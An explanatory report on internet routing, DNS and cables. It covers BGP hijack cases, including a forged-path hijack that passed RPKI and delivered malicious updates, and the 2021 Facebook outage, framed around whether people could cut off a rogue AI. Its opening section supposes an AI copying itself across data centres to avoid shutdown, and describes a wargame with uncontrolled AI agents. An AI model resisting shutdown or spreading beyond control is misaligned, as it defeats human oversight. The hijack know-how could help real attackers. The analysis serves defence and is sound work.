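# Attacks on routing, DNS and connectivity, and what they could do to a distributed AI

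## How traffic crosses the internet, and what it means to disrupt a network without entering it

The internet is made up of about 80,000 separately run networks that carry traffic for one another under shared technical rules. Phone companies, universities, cloud providers, banks and governments run them, and nobody runs the whole internet. A message from one continent to another usually passes through several of these networks, and through buildings and cables that belong to neither the sender nor the receiver.

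Someone who wants to stop a service on the internet can do it in two ways. They can use penetration, which means gaining unauthorised access to a machine or account inside a network, and then switch things off from there. Or they can interfere with something the machines depend on, without entering the network. Either way, the result is disruption, which means that a network or service becomes unreachable or slow. The path of a single request offers many places to interfere.

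### From a name to an address

Suppose someone in London taps a link on a phone to open a photograph stored on a server in Virginia. The link contains the server's name, such as example.org, but networks deliver traffic by number, so the phone first has to find the server's internet address. In IPv4, the older version of the addressing system, an address is a 32-bit number written in four parts, such as 192.0.2.1. IPv6, the newer version, has 128-bit addresses and otherwise works in much the same way.

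The Domain Name System (DNS) is the distributed directory that turns names into addresses. The phone sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for users and usually belongs to the phone company. If the resolver has a recent answer stored, it replies at once. Otherwise it works down a hierarchy. A root server, at the top, refers it to the servers for names ending in .org, one of those refers it to the servers for example.org, and one of those supplies the address. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers, according to *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND. These organisations keep nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world, so losing one machine has little effect.

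### A path that already exists

The phone now puts its request into packets, small blocks of data that each carry the addresses of the sender and the destination. Packets don't specify a route, so each router on the way (a machine that forwards packets) looks up the destination address in a table and passes the packet to the next router. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) continuously updates this table, so it is ready before anyone taps the link.

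BGP works between autonomous systems. An autonomous system is a network, or group of networks, that one organisation runs with one routing policy, and each has its own number. Its routers announce addresses in blocks called prefixes. A /24 prefix fixes the first 24 of an address's 32 bits and leaves 8 free, so it covers 2⁸ = 256 addresses. A /16 leaves 16 bits free and covers 65,536. If two prefixes in a router's table contain the destination, the router follows the longer one, which covers fewer addresses.

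An announcement spreads from neighbour to neighbour:

- The autonomous system that hosts the Virginia server announces to its neighbours that it can deliver packets for a certain prefix.
- Each neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number and passes it on to some or all of its own neighbours. Contracts largely decide which. Operators generally give paying customers routes to everywhere, and give other networks routes only to those customers.
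- By the time the announcement reaches the London phone company, it carries a list of the autonomous systems on the way to Virginia. The company's routers often receive several such lists for the same prefix and choose among them by the company's own preferences and by length.

When a link fails, the routers beside it withdraw the routes that used it, and routers elsewhere switch to another path if they have one. This happens automatically, and most single failures go unnoticed. Basic BGP doesn't check whether a route announcement is true, which makes false routes possible.

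According to a weekly report on the *routing-wg* mailing list of RIPE, a forum of mostly European network operators, the routing table of a router in Japan contained 79,972 autonomous systems and 1,089,146 IPv4 prefixes on 5 December 2026. Nearly two thirds of the prefixes were /24s. Only 11,244 of the autonomous systems carried traffic for others, while the other 68,728, at the edge, announced only their own prefixes. The average path ran through 4.7 autonomous systems, so a typical packet depends on several organisations, often including some that neither end has a contract with. No single router has every route, but Vegoda's *PeeringDB Shows that Automation Drives Network Interconnection Growth* cites a separate count of 78,837 autonomous systems for June 2026, which is close to the router's total.

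### Exchange points and cables

Networks have to connect at physical locations. Two operators can run a private link between their equipment in the same data centre, or both can connect to an internet exchange point, a site where many networks pass traffic to each other. Under this arrangement, called peering, each network accepts traffic for its own users directly from the other, so neither has to send it through a third network.

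Vegoda, who manages the product side of PeeringDB, a database that network operators maintain themselves, counts over 1,300 exchange points and almost 6,000 interconnection facilities, the data centres where networks can connect to each other. Counts of exchange points vary somewhat. Finch (2025), in *Internet Society Pulse*, compared three directories in September 2025, and they listed 1,102, 1,205 and 1,256. Large operators use many sites. More than 1,100 networks are present in ten or more facilities and 85 in fifty or more, so losing one building is only an inconvenience for them.

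Packet Clearing House's *Report on Internet Exchange Point Locations* listed 132 exchange points in the United States in November 2025. It listed 161 countries with at least one and 49 with none. In a country with none, traffic between two local networks may leave by one international link and return by another, which the Internet Society's *IXP Tracker* describes as the expensive alternative to peering. Packet Clearing House argues that a country's internal traffic can survive damage to international cables only if the country has exchange points, root name servers and the name servers for its own country code within its borders.

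Not all traffic passes through public exchange points. APNIC's *Reflections on a transforming interconnection ecosystem* (2026), from the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes traffic consolidating into fewer, larger networks, many of which use private links. Operators are also moving caches, local stores of popular content, deeper into the networks that serve homes and phones. A popular film may well reach the London phone from a cache inside the phone company's own network. The photograph in Virginia isn't in any of these caches, so its packets have to cross an ocean.

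Traffic between continents almost certainly travels by undersea cable. Vermeer cites an estimate that these cables carry more than 99 percent of it. In September, Burdette (2026) reported in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* that the research firm TeleGeography counted 607 cable systems in service and another 102 planned. The count excludes cables used only for power transmission, research networks or private government purposes. One system can have several branches, and the 14 systems in service across the Atlantic make 18 crossings between them.

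The packets travel overland from the landing station in America to the data centre, and the server sends back the photograph. The reply may take a different route, because each network along the way chooses its own path towards London. The whole exchange usually takes well under a second.

### Disruption, penetration and the parts nobody at either end owns

Security specialists group the aims of protecting a system into three, often called the security triad. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the information, integrity means that they cannot alter it, and availability means that the people entitled to use it can do so. The *availability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the standard definition, "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Another definition in the same entry lists flooding network bandwidth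 as one way to damage availability.

Penetration threatens confidentiality, integrity and availability, because an intruder may be able to read files, change them and shut the machine down. Disruption from outside mainly threatens availability. When a flood of traffic stops, the server's files are unread and unchanged, and service can resume. This limits the damage, though an outage of a few hours may still be serious for a hospital or a payment system. Some outside attacks also threaten confidentiality, since a false route can carry traffic past an eavesdropper as well as to a network that drops it.

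Criminal law draws a similar line between entering a system and disrupting it. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* to the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, treats "illegal access" and "system interference" as separate offences. Access means entering all or part of a computer system, and merely sending it a message or file does not count. Interference means seriously hindering the system's operation, for example with a denial-of-service attack. A person who floods a server can therefore be guilty of system interference without having illegally accessed it.

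Disruption is distinctive because the attacker can strike systems that the victim does not control. The owner of the Virginia server controls that server and perhaps the name servers for example.org. The resolver belongs to a phone company, the root servers to 12 other organisations, the path to a string of autonomous systems, the exchange point to its operator and the cable to a consortium or a technology firm. An attack on any of these other systems can make the photograph unreachable from London. The owner cannot prevent such an attack by securing the server, and cannot carry out the repair.

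Losing a building that networks depend on can disrupt them without any attacker. On 7 July 2025, a fire in the Ramses Central building in Cairo killed four people. *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026) describes the building as a critical telecommunications hub and includes the fire in a review of the year's global routing table, alongside changes that operators had made on purpose. The networks that relied on the building could have had a problem that day even if every machine on them had excellent security.

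Shared parts also have drawbacks as targets. They serve many people besides the intended victim, so an attacker who breaks one harms them too. There are usually several of each kind, so traffic can often bypass a broken one. How often and how quickly this happens varies widely from case to case.

### Four causes of an outage

A phone user whose photograph fails to load can't tell from that what caused the outage. The causes can be very different, and they support different conclusions about what an attacker could do. Most cases fall into one of four categories.

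1. An outsider's action. Someone with no authority over the network, and no access to its machines, floods it with traffic, announces a false route to its addresses or cuts a cable that it uses.
2. An order from someone with authority over the network. A government instructs operators to disconnect a region, for instance, and they comply. Nobody has to defeat any security.
3. An operator's mistake. Staff make an error in a configuration, or a system they run behaves in a way they did not foresee. Vermeer mentions a major outage in 2020 in which a provider unintentionally failed to honour route withdrawals from neighbouring networks.
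4. An intrusion used to cause an outage. Attackers first gain access to a machine or account and then use it to take the network down.

Only an outsider's action is direct evidence that people can disrupt a network without entering it. An intrusion that ends in an outage is evidence about breaking in, even if the headlines resemble those for a traffic flood. Orders and mistakes show how much of a network can fail when someone with full control gives a wrong instruction, or a technically correct one for an unwelcome purpose. An outside attacker lacks that control, so a large accidental outage does not prove that outsiders could have caused the same thing.

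The Budapest Convention makes similar distinctions. It treats access and interference as separate offences, excludes lawful government action, and requires intent, so honest mistakes do not count. System interference under the Convention must be done through data, for example by transmitting or deleting it, so severing a cable with an anchor would presumably fall under some other law.

Some events fit none of the four headings. The Cairo fire was an accident, as far as Huston's account shows, and earthquakes and storms break cables too. These cases still show how well networks cope with losing a shared part. Other events are hard to classify because nobody can establish what happened. A ship's crew may drag an anchor across a cable through carelessness or on instructions, and the break looks much the same.

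### Why people ask about cutting off an AI

Governments, companies and network engineers have had ordinary reasons to study disruption for decades. A newer reason is the possibility of a rogue AI, an AI system that acts outside human control and against human intentions. Joshua Keating points out in Vox that current models already run in multiple data centres. A system trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to any other servers it could reach, and stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

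Officials have discussed similar measures in exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game at RAND in which participants advised the US president during a huge cyberattack. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. Halfway through, participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through digital systems worldwide. Many thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. The measures they discussed included isolating data centres that the agents might have compromised, locking down networks in cooperation with China, and unplugging vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it. They also doubted whether the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown of the machines and industrial systems at risk. A game of this kind is better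 evidence of what people would want to try than of what would work.

Cutting a rogue AI's connections might still be possible when removing it from its machines is not. To remove it over the network, people would have to break into those machines, and they would fail if the AI were better at defending them than people were at attacking them. But the AI's traffic would still have to cross routers, exchange points and cables that others control, and interfering with those would not require beating the AI's defences. According to Vermeer, an internet shutdown in such a case would aim to make it harder for the AI to copy itself further and coordinate its copies.

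That argument depends on the answers to two questions:

- Is it easier for human attackers to disrupt a network than to take control of the machines inside it? The argument assumes that it is, at least against a well-defended opponent.
- How far would disruption weaken an AI that runs at many sites? A system whose parts need constant contact with one another could lose a great deal. A set of copies that can each work alone might lose very little, and would still be running when the connections came back.

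## Route hijacks, from YouTube in 2008 to the attacks of 2026

A route hijack is a false BGP announcement that draws traffic meant for another network. The hijacker only has to announce the victim's addresses to a neighbouring network that will accept the announcement and pass it on. It doesn't need access to the victim's machines. Routers on other continents may then send packets to the wrong place.

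### Why a false route spreads

BGP depends on trust between neighbours. When a provider passes on a customer's route, networks further away usually accept it because it came from a provider they deal with, even though they have no contract with the customer. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* calls this a transitive trust model and stresses the provider's check on its own customers. If the provider skips that check, the networks beyond it are trusting routes that it hasn't verified.

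A false route still has to beat the real one. If both cover the same prefix, each usually wins in some parts of the internet. But routers prefer longer prefixes, so a false route to a smaller block inside the victim's range wins on every router that accepts it.

### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube

In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. The obvious method was to filter out packets addressed to YouTube. According to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), a commentary from 24 February, Pakistan Telecom instead set up its own machines with YouTube's addresses. *YouTube Hijacked* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008) suggests that it created an internal route that discarded the packets. Either method would have blocked YouTube inside Pakistan, but the route spread to networks outside the country.

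YouTube was announcing 208.65.152.0/22, a block of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom announced 208.65.153.0/24, which covers 256 of them. Brown and colleagues found that this quarter of the block held all of YouTube's web servers and all of its DNS servers. PCCW Global, one of Pakistan Telecom's providers, passed the route to the rest of the world. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* (2008), a case study by the European address registry, gives the sequence for 24 February in UTC:

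- 18:47. Pakistan Telecom announces the /24. Within two minutes the false route has spread as far as it ever will.
- 20:07. YouTube announces the same /24. Routers now have two routes of equal length and choose by other rules, so some of the traffic returns and the rest still goes to Pakistan.
- 20:18. YouTube announces two /25s, each covering half of the /24. Every router that receives them sends its traffic to YouTube.
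- 20:51. Pakistan Telecom's number begins to appear twice in the false path. This makes the path longer, and more routers switch to YouTube's /24.
- 21:01. PCCW Global withdraws Pakistan Telecom's routes, which ends the hijack after two hours and 14 minutes.

The two /25s had a limited effect because many operators ignore IPv4 prefixes longer than a /24 to keep their routing tables manageable. When RIPE NCC checked afterwards, 112 of the networks that supply its collectors with routes had the /22 and 105 had YouTube's /24, but only 21 had the /25 it looked up. A victim can therefore usually answer a false /24 only with its own /24, and neither route then has the advantage of being more specific.

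Karrenberg (2008) wrote in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of youtube.com hijack* that YouTube became unreachable from "most, if not all, of the Internet". The case study itself is worded more carefully, because its data come from collectors that record routes, not traffic.

In this case, an operator's mistake turned a government order into a worldwide outage. Pakistan Telecom had no authority over YouTube's network and no access to its machines, so anyone able to make the same announcement on purpose could have had the same effect.

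### Forged origins, forged paths and leaks

An announcement lists autonomous systems, ending with the origin, the network where the addresses are. False routes differ in which part of this list is wrong.

- In a forged origin, a network announces someone else's prefix as its own, as Pakistan Telecom did. The traffic ends up with the hijacker, who can discard it, which makes the victim unreachable, or answer it from an imitation of the victim's server.
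- In a forged path, the list ends with the rightful network's number but includes a connection that doesn't exist, usually one between that network and the hijacker. The hijacker can do the same things with the traffic, and the route is harder to recognise as false.
- In a route leak, every entry in the list may be true, but some network has passed the route to a neighbour that should not have received it.

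Terms vary between authors. *A System to Detect Forged-Origin BGP Hijacks* (Holterbach, Alfroy and colleagues, 2024) uses "forged-origin" for attacks that manipulate the path to get past origin checks, which are called forged paths here.

*Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a leak as the spread of announcements "beyond their intended scope". In a typical leak, a company that buys connections from two providers learns routes from one and mistakenly passes them to the other. The second provider prefers routes through its paying customers, so it sends large amounts of traffic through the company's network. The packets may still arrive after a detour, possibly past an eavesdropper, but they are lost if the company's links can't carry the load.

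Telekom Malaysia once leaked about 179,000 prefixes in this way. Hathway leaked only 336 Google prefixes to its provider Airtel, but interrupted Google's services across Europe and Asia. Sriram and colleagues say that most leaks are accidents. They also count as leaks some cases where a network announces other networks' prefixes as its own, so the boundary between leaks and hijacks isn't sharp. China Telecom did this in April 2010 and still delivered the packets it attracted, while the Indonesian company Indosat did it in April 2014 and dropped them.

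A network can also become unreachable without a false route if its operator withdraws the real ones, either by mistake, as Facebook did in October 2021, or on a government's order.

### Origin validation

The main defence against forged origins is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records of which networks may announce which blocks of IP addresses. It works in four steps.

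1. The holder of a prefix signs a Route Origin Authorisation (ROA). This names the autonomous system that may announce the prefix and, optionally, the longest prefix inside it that the same system may announce.
2. Other networks download these records, check the signatures, and reduce them to a list of prefixes, permitted origins and maximum lengths.
3. Their routers compare each incoming route with the list. A route is valid if its origin and length match a record, invalid if records cover the prefix but none of them match, and "not found" if no record covers it.
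4. Networks that practise origin validation drop the invalid routes and keep the others.

Accepting routes that have no record leaves a gap, but refusing them would be worse. In a comment on APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), Job Snijders pointed out that if a registry lost its records by mistake and networks refused all unrecorded routes, nobody could reach anything. Wrong records already cause outages. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, from the network-monitoring company Kentik, reports that a misconfigured ROA for North Korea's only four /24 routes took the country's internet offline.

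A near repeat of the YouTube case happened on 16 June 2026. India had ordered a temporary block on the messaging app Telegram because of fraud around a medical entrance exam. *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) describes how the Indian carrier Rcom announced several of Telegram's prefixes at 07:17 UTC, apparently to discard the traffic, and how the routes leaked abroad. Telegram had ROAs for all its routes. Only 1.6 percent of Kentik's sources of routing data showed the false route to one of Telegram's main prefixes, and only a small part of Telegram's worldwide traffic was misdirected. Telegram responded by announcing longer prefixes, and at 16:14 UTC Rcom began announcing those too.

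RPKI probably deserves much of the credit, but not all of it, because Rcom's false route was no more specific than Telegram's real one and many routers would have chosen the real one anyway. Twitter is a fairer before-and-after comparison. In February 2021, during the coup in Myanmar, a local provider leaked a route meant to block Twitter and disrupted the service around the region. Twitter then created ROAs for all its routes. When a Russian network leaked a similar route a year later, the damage abroad was greatly limited, according to Madory.

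Coverage has grown quickly. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reported that 60.3 percent of IPv4 routes were valid in February, 37.7 percent were not found and 2.0 percent were invalid. In October, IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) put coverage at 70 percent, up from 54 percent a year earlier. Much of the increase came from China, where coverage rose from 4 percent to 81 percent in a few months from April. A record only helps if other networks reject the routes that conflict with it, and many large ones now do. Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

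### The campaign against Chinese carriers

A route with a forged path can pass origin validation because its origin is correct. Between June and October 2026, hijackers used both methods against the same group of companies. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs the hijacks from public routing archives.

From 10 June to 7 July, two autonomous systems announced 13 /24 prefixes belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom as their own. None of the prefixes had a ROA, so origin validation had nothing to compare the announcements with. The announcements came in bursts with a median length of 5.5 minutes. The longest that any one observer saw lasted 138 minutes.

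The method changed on 19 July, when new routes gave a real carrier as the origin and inserted one of the two systems, AS402425, just before it in the path. On the first day these routes covered six China Unicom blocks with about 1.44 million addresses, while the 13 earlier prefixes had covered 3,328 addresses in total. A snapshot on 1 August contained 1,294 China Mobile prefixes. The number later fell to 76, and after 14 October there were none.

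BGPKIT nearly missed this second phase. It first searched only for routes with one of the two systems as the origin, and concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July. Searching the whole path revealed almost three more months of activity. The campaign's change of method came while Chinese carriers were publishing ROAs in bulk. This may be a coincidence, but a hijacker who wanted to get around the new records would have had to do something like this.

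The archives don't show how much traffic moved or what the hijackers wanted. A larger prefix doesn't necessarily mean greater damage. Many of the later routes covered the carriers' own large blocks rather than small pieces of them, so routers didn't automatically prefer them to the real routes.

### From a false route to a malicious update

The most serious hijack of 2026 combined a forged path with a longer prefix. The victim was Softaculous, whose software for hosting companies includes Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual machines. Softaculous's servers had addresses in 162.55.0.0/16, a block belonging to the German hosting company Hetzner.

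At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, a route to 162.55.80.0/24 appeared. Its path ran through two Romanian networks, NexonHost and its transit provider Zet.net, and ended with Hetzner's AS number, although Hetzner hadn't announced it. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, explains that RPKI rated the route valid because it showed the origin named in Hetzner's ROA, which allowed any prefix length from /16 to /24. No other /24 route covered those addresses, so the false route had no competition.

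The hijacked route reached 584 observation points within a minute, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026). Virtualizor's own account, *Security Incident* (2026), uses a sample of 368 networks. At the hijack's peak, about 72 percent of them were sending traffic for these addresses towards the attacker. The average over the whole incident was about 28 percent, because the route kept disappearing.

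Softaculous encrypted its connections, which should have protected its customers. An encrypted connection relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular domain name, and a server without a valid certificate triggers a warning. The attacker got a valid one from Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that tests whether an applicant controls a domain by requesting a response from the server at that domain's address. To guard against hijacks, Let's Encrypt sends the request from five places on the internet and requires most of the responses to agree, which works against a false route that reaches only some regions. Here the route had spread so widely that the attacker's server could answer enough of the requests, and the certificate appeared 33 minutes after the hijack began.

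Some Virtualizor installations then checked for updates and received a malicious package from the attackers' server. Virtualizor's update program didn't verify signatures, so it installed the package, which gave the attackers lasting access. The company believes that only a handful of servers were affected but can't list them, because their requests don't appear in its logs. One hosting provider, AlbaHost, found the attackers' changes on 5 of its 34 machines.

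The hijackers used the attack on routing as a way into the machines of Softaculous's customers. They could instead have discarded the traffic and kept much of the internet from reaching Softaculous for many hours, but access to those machines was apparently worth more to them. Attackers had used false certificates in the same way in a 2022 hijack that targeted the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap.

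Hetzner took about 12 hours to respond. At around 08:50 on 29 August it announced the /24 itself, and the diversion stopped within minutes. It withdrew that route in the afternoon, and the attacker resumed the hijack at about 20:00. The second wave lasted until Hetzner announced the /24 again the next morning, 33 hours after the first began. Nobody has established who sent the false route. Madory suggests either a compromise at NexonHost or a customer who exploited gaps in its security.

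A stricter ROA that permitted only the /16 would have made the false route invalid. Madory thinks the route would then have spread so little that Let's Encrypt's test would have worked. Hetzner had made this change by 3 September. But Everywan, a networking company, points out that the strict ROA would also have made Hetzner's own emergency /24 invalid. An operator with strict records has to update them before it can announce an emergency route like this.

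### Stolen mining power

In November hijackers diverted the work of Bitcoin miners without breaking into them. Miners are computers that compete for newly issued coins by making enormous numbers of guesses. Most join a pool, which hands out work and divides the rewards. *SECURITY ALERT*, from the pool operator Braiins, describes false routes that sent miners to an impostor pool. The miners connected over Stratum V1, an unencrypted protocol that gives them no way to verify the pool's identity.

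Between 7 and 12 November, Braiins recorded 19 episodes, mostly in Brazil and Argentina. Each affected 120 to 400 sites and lasted between 90 seconds and three hours. Four larger ones followed on 20 November, mostly in Europe. Each hit 1,050 to 1,600 sites for 6 to 49 minutes, and the largest diverted 1.9 exahashes (1.9 × 10¹⁸ guesses) per second. Even so, the rewards stayed below $17,000, according to EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026).

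The machines kept computing at full speed, while the real pool's dashboard showed that some of them were contributing nothing. For the owners, this was more a loss of income than an outage. Braiins recommends an encrypted protocol or a program that adds encryption, both of which it offers. Encryption would have stopped the impostor from giving the miners work, but it couldn't have returned their traffic to the real pool.

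### Path validation, filters and monitoring

Autonomous System Provider Authorisation (ASPA) extends RPKI's checks from a route's origin to its path. The holder of an autonomous system signs a list of its providers, the networks it pays to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. According to *ASPA in the RPKI Dashboard* (Bruijnzeels, 2026), other networks' routers use these lists to classify each hop in a route's path as "provider", "not a provider", or "no record". If a route arrives from a customer and any hop in its path is "not a provider", the route is invalid.

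In the Softaculous hijack, the false path implied that NexonHost was a provider of Hetzner. If Hetzner had published an ASPA record listing its providers and Zet.net had checked it, Zet.net would have found that NexonHost wasn't listed and rejected the route. The same test catches many leaks, because when a company passes one provider's routes to another, the path implies that the company is a provider to its own provider.

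ASPA works when only some networks use it, because a missing record doesn't make a route invalid. But nobody can check a hop if its record is missing. At the start of 2026, about 0.5 percent of autonomous systems had published a record, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) gives 2.54 percent for July, when APNIC (2026) announced that it had opened the system to its members. Zhang (2026) counted records from 4,136 networks by 16 November in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*. That is about 5 percent of the autonomous systems in the routing table, roughly ten times the share at the start of the year. Fewer networks check the records than publish them.

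A much older defence would have stopped both Pakistan Telecom and the Softaculous hijackers. A provider can list the prefixes each customer may announce and refuse all others. PCCW Global didn't do this in 2008. In 2026 Zet.net accepted a Hetzner prefix from a customer that didn't own it, so either it had no such filter or its filter failed. Operators have no standard tool for building these filters, and many maintain them by hand or accept any announcement they receive.

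Monitoring can shorten a hijack but can't prevent one. Madory argues that Hetzner could have noticed the Softaculous hijack early because a new /24 had appeared in its address space, and nearly every observer saw it arriving through one little-known hosting company. Monitoring data isn't always reliable, though. In May 2026 a post to a mailing list for network operators accused a network of hijacking several Chinese carriers. Sun (2026) investigated and replied that the false routes had appeared on only one public monitoring site, because of a filtering fault, and had never reached the wider internet.

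The opposite error is also possible. IETF's *Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk* (2026), a draft circulated within the body that sets internet standards, describes hijacks that their victims can't see. Suppose a network drops an invalid /24 but its provider accepts it. The network's own routing table looks normal because it still has the genuine route to the larger block. It follows that route and sends its packets to the provider, which forwards them to the hijacker.

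### How useful hijacking is for disruption

Hijacking a route takes a BGP connection to a provider that doesn't filter properly, so a home user can't do it. Tens of thousands of networks have BGP connections, as do some of their customers, so there are many possible hijackers. An intruder could also hijack a route by taking over a router, but that would count as penetration.

Attackers can also use fraud to get the connection they need for a hijack. In July 2025 somebody used forged documents and a similar domain name to pose as a small Indonesian internet provider, and persuaded a multinational carrier to connect them. They then hijacked addresses belonging to LACNIC, the Latin American registry, three times, for about 20, 15 and 5 minutes. The carrier had failed to check who its customer was, and APNIC's account of the case stresses that the attacker didn't break RPKI.

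A false route can spread worldwide in a minute or two. The share of traffic it attracts varies widely, from nearly all in the YouTube case to a small fraction in the Telegram case. Origin validation has made crude hijacks much less effective, but a forged path combined with a loose ROA can still reach most of the internet.

Victims notice outages, so hijackers who want to cause one have a harder time staying hidden than those who want to steal. YouTube responded after 80 minutes, in an era with fewer tools. The LACNIC hijacks came to light when a user couldn't send email, though the staff first took this for an ordinary fault and planned to look into it the next day. If the traffic still gets an answer, as it did from the impostor pool, the victim may take longer to suspect anything. But if an outsider takes down a popular service, engineers at several companies will be looking for the cause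 within the hour.

Once the hijack is found, the victim can announce a competing route, and the hijacker's provider can withdraw the false one, usually within minutes. A hijacker can keep an outage going only while other companies cooperate or fail to act. The Softaculous attack lasted 33 hours, including a long interruption, against a victim whose hosting company was slow to react. A determined attacker with several connections could repeat the attack, though each attempt would risk exposing another connection.

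The available statistics suggest that hijacking is becoming rarer. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет лихорадит* ("The internet is feverish"), cites figures from the security company CURATOR showing that the number of networks seen hijacking routes fell by 38.2 percent in a year, while the number seen leaking them fell by only 6.4 percent. CURATOR counted 11 global leaks and one hijack in the third quarter of 2026. This count can't be complete, because the Softaculous hijack and much of the campaign against Chinese carriers happened in that quarter.

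The deliberate hijacks whose purpose is known were mostly thefts or steps towards a break-in. The best evidence that a false route can cut off a large service comes from government blocks that accidentally spread beyond the networks they were meant for. This evidence applies to deliberate attacks too, because routers respond to a false announcement in the same way whatever the motive. It shows that an outsider can make a chosen range of addresses unreachable for an hour or two, and perhaps for a day if the defenders are slow. A service with addresses in many separate prefixes would be harder to cut off, because the hijacker would have to get other networks to prefer the false route for each prefix.

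## The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable worldwide for about six hours. A command from Facebook's own maintenance system, which had authority over the whole network, caused the outage. It therefore doesn't show that a large network can be broken from outside, though people often cite it as proof of that.

### From a maintenance command to a missing name

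Facebook published its own account the next day. Its large data centres held the millions of machines that stored users' data and did most of the computing, and smaller facilities connected the company to the rest of the internet. The backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of optical fibre, joined all of these sites. When someone opened the app, the request went to the nearest small facility and then across the backbone to a data centre.

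Facebook's engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router. During one of these jobs, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook had a tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

The loss of the backbone would have stopped the services by itself, because the small facilities could no longer fetch anything from the data centres. A safety rule for Facebook's DNS servers, which were also in the small facilities, made the outage worse. A server that couldn't reach the data centres would withdraw its own BGP routes, because losing contact usually meant that its connection was faulty. The rule is sensible when one facility has a problem and the others can take over, but this time every facility lost contact at once. All of the DNS servers withdrew their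 routes, so nobody outside could reach them even though they were still running.

### What other networks saw

Krebs on Security (2021), a news site that covered the outage as it happened, reported that Doug Madory of Kentik had traced the change to 15:39 UTC. Cloudflare, which runs a popular public DNS resolver, saw a burst of route changes from Facebook at about the same time. Its engineers at first suspected their own resolver. Martinho and Strickx write in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that they opened an internal incident at 15:51 and noticed at 15:58 that the routes to Facebook's DNS servers had disappeared.

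Resolvers can hide a brief DNS failure by using stored answers, but Facebook let them keep its answers for only five minutes, according to *Facebook Outage of 2021*. The IP address of Facebook's website stayed reachable for much of the outage, but phones couldn't look it up once the stored answers had expired. Anyone who entered the address directly would presumably have reached a small facility cut off from Facebook's data centres.

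Apps and users kept retrying, and Martinho and Strickx estimated that resolvers were handling 30 times as many queries as usual. In *What happened on the Internet during the Facebook outage*, Martinho and Zejnilovic looked at about 400 other domains that embedded Facebook scripts, such as "like" buttons, and found that their pages took 1.5 times as long to load. They also checked Cloudflare's firewall data for signs of an attack and found nothing unusual.

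Facebook's route announcements picked up again at around 21:00, and the name facebook.com worked again at 21:20, five and a half hours after it disappeared. The services took somewhat longer to return. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* cites an estimate that Facebook lost about $60 million. For many users, losing WhatsApp mattered more, because in much of the world people use it instead of text messages. Madory told the magazine that when his family lived in Spain, his sons' school and sports teams communicated entirely through WhatsApp.

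### Why the repair was slow

Engineers can often restore a withdrawn route in minutes, but only if they can reach the router. Facebook's engineers normally reached their routers over the network that had just failed. Large operators keep out-of-band access, a separate way to reach equipment when the main network is down, but Facebook's failed too.

Facebook hasn't explained why the backup failed, and it told *Communications of the ACM* that it had nothing to add to its published account. In *Facebook post-mortems*, Nussbacher (2021) asked other network operators whether the backup had depended on DNS.

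The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate. Facebook ran its email and internal messaging under the same domains as its public services, so staff, most of whom were working from home, had trouble talking to each other.

Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres. It had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and the routers inside to be hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers needed extra time to get in and start working. Krebs on Security relayed a New York Times reporter's claim that employees' badges had stopped opening doors, which Facebook didn't mention in its own account. Facebook judged that the extra security was worth an occasional slow recovery.

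Even after the backbone returned, the engineers couldn't switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the services again. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" exercises, in which it deliberately took a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, but the exercises helped its engineers restore the load gradually without another major failure.

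### Could an outsider have caused it?

The outage is good evidence of how far the effects of one action can spread through a network's dependencies, but a stranger on the internet has no way to send a command like the one that caused it.

Johnny Young, a former cybersecurity expert in IBM's cloud division, told Communications of the ACM that, based on Facebook's account of the outage, a hacker who had breached the network could have taken it all down with one router command. That seems plausible, but the hacker would first have had to get into the network.

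An outsider could more easily have attacked the DNS servers. Pakistan Telecom's false route in 2008 had covered all of YouTube's DNS servers, and a similar route, or a large enough flood of traffic, might have made facebook.com impossible to look up. Users would have noticed quickly, because DNS answers expired after five minutes, and the outage would have looked much the same to them as the real one. But the backbone would have kept running, and Facebook's engineers would probably have kept much of their access to the equipment, making the repair far easier.

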